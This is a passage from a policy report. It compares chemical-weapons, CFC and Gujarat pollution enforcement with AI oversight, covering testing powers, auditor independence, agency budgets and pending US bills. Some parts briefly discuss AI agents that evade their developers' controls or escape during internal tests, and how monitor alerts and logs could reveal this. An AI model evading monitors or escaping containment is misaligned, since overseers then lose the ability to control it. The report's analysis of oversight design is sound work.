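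The inspectorate has been much less successful with weapons that governments did not declare. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Chlorine is especially hard to control because water treatment and industry depend on it, so the treaty can ban its use as a weapon but not its production. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a separate UN–OPCW team that had been identifying those responsible for attacks in Syria.

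Russia announced that year that it had destroyed the last of its chemical weapons. In March 2018 someone poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. OPCW laboratories confirmed what the substance was, but the OPCW's earlier work in Russia had not prevented the attack.

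Inspectors don't explain the whole difference between the two treaties. They would have had a harder job under the biological treaty, because a small laboratory can grow a pathogen and quickly destroy the evidence, while a military stock of chemical weapons fills warehouses. The Cold War had also ended by the time the chemical treaty took effect. The destruction of declared stocks shows that inspectors can help willing governments prove they have disarmed, but it is weaker evidence that inspectors can stop a government that wants to cheat.

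### Why some effects lasted

The table compares the cases by what people could use instead, who noticed the evasion and what anyone did about it.

| What was cut off | Alternative | How others noticed | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine precursors, 1995 | Other ingredients and suppliers | Drug prices, purity and hospital records | New controls on the next ingredient or source | Effect mostly gone within 18 months |
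| Original OxyContin, 2010 | Heroin and other opioids | Death records | More money for treatment, years later | Less OxyContin misuse, no net fall in deaths |
| CFC-11 | Gases less harmful to ozone | Air samples taken outside the emitting country | A Chinese crackdown | Lasting, apart from several years of violations |
| Nuclear technology for Iraq | An older method and secret purchases | A defector, then inspectors after a war | Forced dismantling, then wider inspection powers | Controls alone did not stop the programme |
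| Soviet biological weapons | Domestic production | Defectors | Very little until the 1990s | The treaty did not stop the programme |
| Chemical weapons | Undeclared stocks and ordinary chlorine | OPCW investigators and laboratories | Condemnation and sanctions, but a veto blocked some UN action | Declared stocks destroyed, some attacks continued |

A less harmful alternative can help a ban last. Manufacturers could give up CFCs partly because other gases did the same job with less damage to the ozone layer. But pseudoephedrine, the alternative to ephedrine, produced the same methamphetamine, and heroin, the alternative to OxyContin, was more dangerous. Chips are closer to the drug ingredients, because a Chinese AI company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips can use Huawei's, rent capacity abroad or find more efficient algorithms, and all of these can lead to the same kind of model.

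How long a limit lasts also depends on how long it takes to find an alternative. Concentration among suppliers is not enough to make a limit last. At the time of the 1995 operation, two suppliers apparently provided more than half of the precursors, but the price still recovered within four months because other firms could supply the chemicals quickly. A few firms also dominate key steps in chipmaking, but a new producer of advanced chips needs years to build factories and learn how to run them. Limits on chips should therefore last longer and give governments more time.

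Evasion will probably be harder to detect for AI than it was for CFC-11. Chips release no distinctive gas that a station in a neighbouring country could sample. Satellites can reveal a large data centre and its power supply, but they can't show whether someone smuggled the chips or what the chips are computing. Defectors and informants, who exposed the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, can reveal both, but a government can't count on one coming forward in time.

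Someone with power over the offender also has to act on what is detected. The Chinese government could close illegal CFC-11 factories in China, and other members of the Montreal Protocol expected it to. It has much less reason to stop Chinese companies from buying smuggled American chips, which help them compete. The response therefore has to come from the United States, or from countries such as Singapore and Malaysia that the chips pass through.

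## What makes oversight effective, and what AI oversight has

Oversight works better when evaluators are independent of the companies they assess, know where to look, and have enough money and staff. Whoever discovers a violation also needs the power to act on it. Three experiments in the western Indian state of Gujarat give unusually good evidence on these conditions.

Economists ran the experiments with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. They randomly chose which plants came under a new form of oversight, so the groups they compared should have been alike in other respects. That removes the main doubt about the studies of savings institutions, fisheries, forests and medicines. But every experiment involved the same regulator, and inspectors can measure dust from a chimney much more easily than a tendency in an AI model.

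### Power to act on findings

The board ordered 318 large coal-burning plants in and around Surat to install devices that continuously measure the dust and soot leaving their chimneys. A random draw put 162 into a new emissions market and left 156 under the old rules. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) found that the plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 per cent less than the others.

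Under the old rules, a plant had to keep the concentration of dust in its chimney gas below a limit, and inspectors visited occasionally to check. About a third of the plants broke the limit. In the market, the board capped the total weight of dust that all 162 plants could emit. It issued permits for one kilogram each, gave away 80 per cent of them, sold the rest at auction and let the plants trade. At the end of each period of four to six weeks, a plant without enough permits paid 200 rupees for every kilogram it was short, compared with an average bid of under 13 rupees for a permit in the first period. The board took the fine from a deposit that the plant had already paid, so it didn't have to collect the money afterwards.

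Plants held enough permits 99 per cent of the time. The board had fined a couple of them after the first period, which helped convince the rest that it would enforce the rules.

The monitors alone could not have done this. In an earlier randomised trial, installing them had no effect on emissions. Under the existing rules, officials could penalise a plant only on the basis of a sample taken in person. They could use continuous readings to decide which plant to visit, but not to support a fine.

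Some of the fall of 20 to 30 per cent came from a stricter limit and some from better compliance. The trial can't separate the two, so it can't isolate the effect of the power to fine. Plants outside the market still had a limit, but the market's cap was stricter, and the board lowered it from 280 to 170 tons a month once the monitors showed that its first guess had been too high. Still, monitoring achieved nothing under a weakly enforced limit until officials could act on the readings. It then also helped them set the limit, which they would otherwise have had to guess.

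AI testing in the United States is closer to Surat's old rules than to its market. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, executive order 14409 of June 2026 provides for voluntary government access to new models for up to 30 days, but expressly does not authorise compulsory licences, clearance or permits. Officials may learn that a model is dangerous, but the order gives them no way to stop its release.

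They might improvise, as they did when they used export law against Fable 5, but developers can't predict which findings will lead to an improvised penalty. In Surat, the market's rules set out the fines before anyone traded.

Trump's later measures added little legal power. In September he asked leading AI companies to carry out "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but his administration has not explained how it will check that they do, according to La Nación. He also named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

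The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model itself, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover is therefore €600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. A panel of independent scientists can also send the Commission a formal alert about a model, so outside findings can lead to legal action. These powers are only a few months old, and developers may not take the fines seriously if the Commission doesn't act on the first clear violation.

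Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release. It tests models by agreement with the developers, who may fix the problems it finds. This arrangement works as long as developers value the institute's help more than they worry about what it might find.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to submit certain models to the National Security Agency for review before release. Members of both parties have also backed bills that would make developers of the most advanced models adopt a risk management framework, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm adds that any such law would need the agreement of a Democratic Congress and a Republican president, so its timing and scope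 are uncertain.

### Independence from the companies under review

In 1996 a court in Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose the right to practise if they cheated. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors and plants both told researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Taking the readings usually cost more than that, so some auditors were presumably inventing them.

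Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on half of 473 plants. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a common pool. A separate agency repeated 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeats.

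At plants under the ordinary system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed the plant within the legal limit, often by a margin too small to attract attention. The reform cut that by 23 percentage points, to about 6 per cent. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly at plants under the reform. They were able to do the job properly, but the ordinary system had led them to report falsely.

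Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings usually vary), mostly at the dirtiest plants. The board keeps its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so these plants risked the most from an honest report. If the board had no power to punish, more honest audits might have reduced pollution no more than the monitors in Surat did.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the whole reform at once, so their experiment can't show how much each part contributed, though they have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped. This uncertainty is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the reform in AI, because most AI proposals include only some of its parts.

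AI developers still choose most of their evaluators, though the British and American testing bodies have also examined models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing safety claims about AI as resting entirely on tests by the developers or by firms they selected. But the British and American bodies depend on the developers' consent, and La Nación reports that companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them.

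The clearinghouse that Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose in that memo is much like the reform in Gujarat. AI companies would pay fees into a fund, and a federal body would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, so a company could not reward a lenient auditor with more work.

The plan has two gaps. Companies would opt in to the fees, whereas plants in Gujarat had to submit an audit or risk being closed. A developer with something to hide has the most reason to stay out, unless insurers, customers or the law penalise it for doing so. The plan also relies on accreditation, but 29 per cent of the readings in Gujarat were false before the reform, even though auditors there had long been accredited. Unannounced repeat checks would probably do more to keep auditors honest.

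Repeating a fifth of the readings is enough to catch an auditor who lies habitually. If the auditor files n false readings, the chance that at least one is repeated is 1 − 0.8^n, which is 89 per cent for ten false readings but only 20 per cent for one. A dozen AI developers may produce just a few important safety reports a year, and one false report could do great harm, so a second team should check all the reports that matter most. This would still cost much less than visiting hundreds of factories.

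Paying AI evaluators for accuracy is harder. A second laboratory can check a chimney reading by measuring the same chimney. A second team of AI evaluators can prove the first wrong by finding a dangerous ability it missed, but if neither team finds one, it may still exist. A fund could pay a bonus for finding something that the developer's own tests overlooked. Evaluators would then have a reason to exaggerate small problems, so somebody would also need to grade the findings.

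Random assignment also needs a fair number of qualified evaluators. Only a handful of groups can currently test the most advanced models, and some already work for the companies they would have to judge. A common fund could help by paying new groups before any developer hires them.

California's SB 53 is milder, requiring a large developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators but not to hire any. An earlier draft would have required yearly audits from 2030. States may act on AI sooner than Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bipartisan House proposal would let the federal government override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). If the override covered audits, a state might be unable to require them even though no federal law did.

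Evaluators that are independent of companies can still depend on politicians. The White House recently asked officials at CAISI, the US testing centre, to report informally to one of its offices, former officials told La Nación. Critics fear that the centre will soften or withhold findings. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Both could happen, but a larger centre would still be a poor check if it couldn't publish unwelcome results.

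Secrecy makes this harder to judge. Under order 14409, the government tests models' hacking abilities against classified benchmarks, and the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. There are also no public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get a model early.

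Some of the secrecy is justified because a published list of hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train their models on the answers. Liu proposes bringing in research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Their staff work in secure facilities, and their agreements restrict other work, so they don't rely on AI companies for money. They do rely on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they are a more convincing check on developers than on the NSA. She also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISSI's parent body, publish the criteria for trusted partners, which would reveal nothing about the tests.

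### Knowing where to look

A government that adds inspectors may get little for its money if they visit the wrong places. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes another experiment, in which the Gujarat board increased its inspections of 481 plants from 2009 to 2011 and kept its usual schedule for 479 others. Each plant in the first group was due one extra inspection early in the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each of the next three quarters, an average of about three extra inspections a year. The total number of inspections more than doubled.

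The extra inspections raised compliance only slightly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) concluded in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that these inspections were poorly targeted because they were assigned at random. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they concentrated on those they suspected most. Half of all plants got less than one visit a year, while those expected to be dirtiest could get ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, and since the board reserved its severe penalties for those, many of the extra visits would have had no consequence.

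The researchers then modeled how the board chose its targets. In their simulations, the inspections that officials assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on both the model and the experiment, so it is less certain than the small change in compliance. They also found that the board had poor information about individual plants, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

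This result means that an agency's budget is a weak measure of what the agency can achieve, and that the link between staffing and fish recovery in marine protected areas may partly reflect how well the wardens knew where to go. Staff still matter, because a board with no inspectors could not have used even perfect information.

Officials who choose whom to inspect can go easy on a favoured company or overlook a kind of violation they don't expect. A small number of random inspections can guard against both. Suppose an agency makes 100 visits, and a random visit achieves a third as much as a chosen one. If the agency makes 10 of the visits at random, it gets the benefit of about 93 chosen visits, a loss of less than 7 per cent, and it learns roughly how much it misses when it chooses whom to inspect.

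For AI, officials first have to choose which models to test. Order 14409 directs them towards models with strong hacking abilities, but gives them no useful guidance on models that could help someone make a pathogen or that tend to evade their developers' controls. The American AI Security Act would also cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It would give reviewers information about the model's training, the results of the developer's own safety tests and the developer's release plans, which would help them decide what to test in the short time they have.

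Both would still focus on the period just before release, so they would miss incidents during earlier internal tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The EU's rules have a similar gap. Their duties apply to models that a developer has placed on the European market, so they largely don't cover a model that the developer runs only for its own research.

Officials could fill some of this gap without reviewing everything an AI company does. Developers' monitoring systems already produce alerts, so a regulator could ask each developer to report regularly how many tasks its agents ran internally, how many alerts the monitors raised, how many of those were real and how long staff took to respond. A developer with far fewer alerts per million tasks than its rivals would have either very safe agents or very weak monitors, and an inspector could find out which. Developers could still report false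 totals, so inspectors would need to check some of them against the original logs.

When a plant's monitor in Surat sent no readings for a while, the board assumed that the plant had been emitting at a high rate, and it raised the assumed rate as more data went missing. The plant then had to buy permits for pollution that it may never have produced. Plants in the market reported their data more reliably than the others, though the others had largely caught up by the end. Regulators could treat missing AI logs the same way. A developer that couldn't produce the records of a hacking test would have to respond as if an agent had escaped, for example by halting similar tests until it had inspected the environment.

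The rule would be unfair to a developer that lost its records through no fault of its own, as it was to plants that lost their internet connection. But without it, a company is better off having no record of an escape than having a complete record.

### Money and staff

The US centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to La Nación. The European AI Office is part of the Commission, so it has no directly comparable budget. In 2024 the Commission planned for it to have more than 140 staff, but only some would supervise the most capable models. The rest would work on other parts of the AI Act or help European companies develop AI.

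| Body | Resources | Can it demand a model for testing? | What can it do about a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | $10 million a year | No | Advise the Commerce Department and the White House |
| AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) | About $80 million a year | No | Tell the developer and publish |
| AI Office (European Union) | More than 140 staff planned in 2024, for all its work | Yes | The Commission can order changes, fine the developer or have the model withdrawn |

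Oversight bodies' funding is therefore poorly matched to their powers. The British institute is well funded for its size but can't require developers to do anything. The Commission has broad powers, but its experts have to cover many models, and a developer facing a large fine will contest the details of every test.

By a rough calculation, the US centre could employ 25 specialists if each cost $400,000 a year, including computing and secure offices, and it spent nothing on anything else. METR has six people at Anthropic alone. Placing six at each of a dozen developers would take 72 people and cost about $29 million a year, nearly three times the centre's budget. In six months, METR raised commitments worth seven times the centre's annual budget.

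$29 million is not much by the standards of other regulators. Congress gave BIS, which enforces export controls, about eight times as much for 2026. A government that could afford to enforce chip controls could therefore also afford a serious testing centre, and the lack of one is mostly a political choice.

The centre has also had trouble keeping leaders. Its director was dismissed within days of being hired in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of its parent institute has been running it alongside his own job. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports. More money alone would not fix these problems, and experts with well-paid alternatives may be reluctant to join an office with such an uncertain future.

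Congress may soon increase the centre's budget. House Republicans hope to pass a bill from the summer before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill would establish the centre in law and provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget and more than the British institute has. In June, the House science committee approved a bill to give the centre a legal basis and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

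Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it. A separate law has to provide the money each year, and Congress often provides less than it has authorised. A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish, but a president could still leave it without a permanent director or tell it not to publish.

Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. These majorities may push for more oversight, and their leaders have promised many investigations of AI companies and of the administration's dealings with them. Hearings cost very little and can force officials to explain why they stopped publishing results, but they can't replace a staff of testers.

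An agency also needs time. Greenstone and colleagues proposed emissions markets to Indian regulators in 2010, and the one in Surat opened in 2019. In between, experts had to write technical standards for the monitors, private firms had to learn to install and maintain them, and officials had to draft rules and train the plants' managers. AI regulators could move faster because developers already record much of what their models do. But there is no agreed standard for testing an AI agent, whereas everyone knew how to define what the monitors in Surat measured.

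Private evaluators can do some of the work sooner. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked in La Nación what role is left for government testing if companies are encouraged to hire their own evaluators. Gottheimer's answer is that outside groups can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Given those limits, it could be sensible for government staff to run the classified tests and use the legal powers, while outside groups spend months inside a company examining how it trains its models and uses them internally. The government would still need enough of its own experts to recognise a bad report from an outside group.

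### A checklist for a proposed restriction

Anyone assessing a proposed limit on AI can ask five questions: what would have to be measured, who would measure it, what access they would have, what would follow from a bad result, and what would happen if the staff and money never arrived. Sponsors of bills seldom discuss the last question. The table applies all five to the executive order and two bills.

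| Question | Executive order 14409 | American AI Security Act | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must someone measure? | Hacking ability | Abilities that could enable serious cyber attacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Training compute for the temporary cap; for the permanent ban, whether a system matches people across a broad range of tasks |
| Who measures it? | The NSA, which also sets the standard | The NSA, under rules from the Commerce Department | A new federal agency |
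| With what access? | The model, for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | The model and information on training, tests and release plans, by law | Whatever the agency's rules provide |
| What follows from a bad result? | Nothing compulsory | The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release | The agency can refuse approval |
| What happens without enough staff? | Developers release their models untested | Developers can release a model once the deadline passes | The pause continues |

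The American AI Security Act looks much stricter than the executive order except in the last row of the table. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend that by another 30. If it didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model. If developers submitted 24 models a year and the NSA had enough staff to review 18, the law would allow the other six to reach the public without a completed review. The number of submissions could be much higher, because a substantial change to a model would also trigger a review. Several developers might also submit models in the same month, by chance or on purpose, which would make the deadlines harder to meet.

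The deadline does protect developers from an agency that delays a harmless model for months, as BIS has sometimes done with export licences. The Sanders–Casar bill gives them no such protection. Whether it is worse to delay a harmless model or release a dangerous one depends on the harm at stake. A deadline that favours release suits a model whose worst effects would be reversible much better than it suits one that might help someone start an epidemic.

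If a deadline passes before the NSA finishes its review, legislators could let the developer offer the model to a limited group of identified customers until the review is done. The developer could then earn some money and defenders could use the model, but both would still have a reason to press for the review. This would not help with risks from internal use, since the developer would be running the model anyway.

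Oversight also needs to combine independent information with consequences. A bill might let an agency withdraw a model but give it access only to the developer's own test scores, which would be like asking the Gujarat board to fine plants based on reports from auditors the plants had hired. Another might give an agency excellent access but attach no consequences to what it finds, as happened with the first monitors in Surat. More funding under either bill would mostly expand what the agency already had rather than add what was missing.

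It also matters whether those affected by a gap in oversight can fix it. Surat's plants paid for gaps in their own data, which gave them a reason to fix their equipment. An AI developer can't fix a shortage of reviewers at the NSA, however long its model waits. Fees could help, if the agency set them and paying did not let developers choose their reviewer. Drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration to review their products since 1992. With a similar fee for each AI model, a review agency's income would rise with the number of models it had to test, rather than depend on what Congress had expected a year or two earlier.
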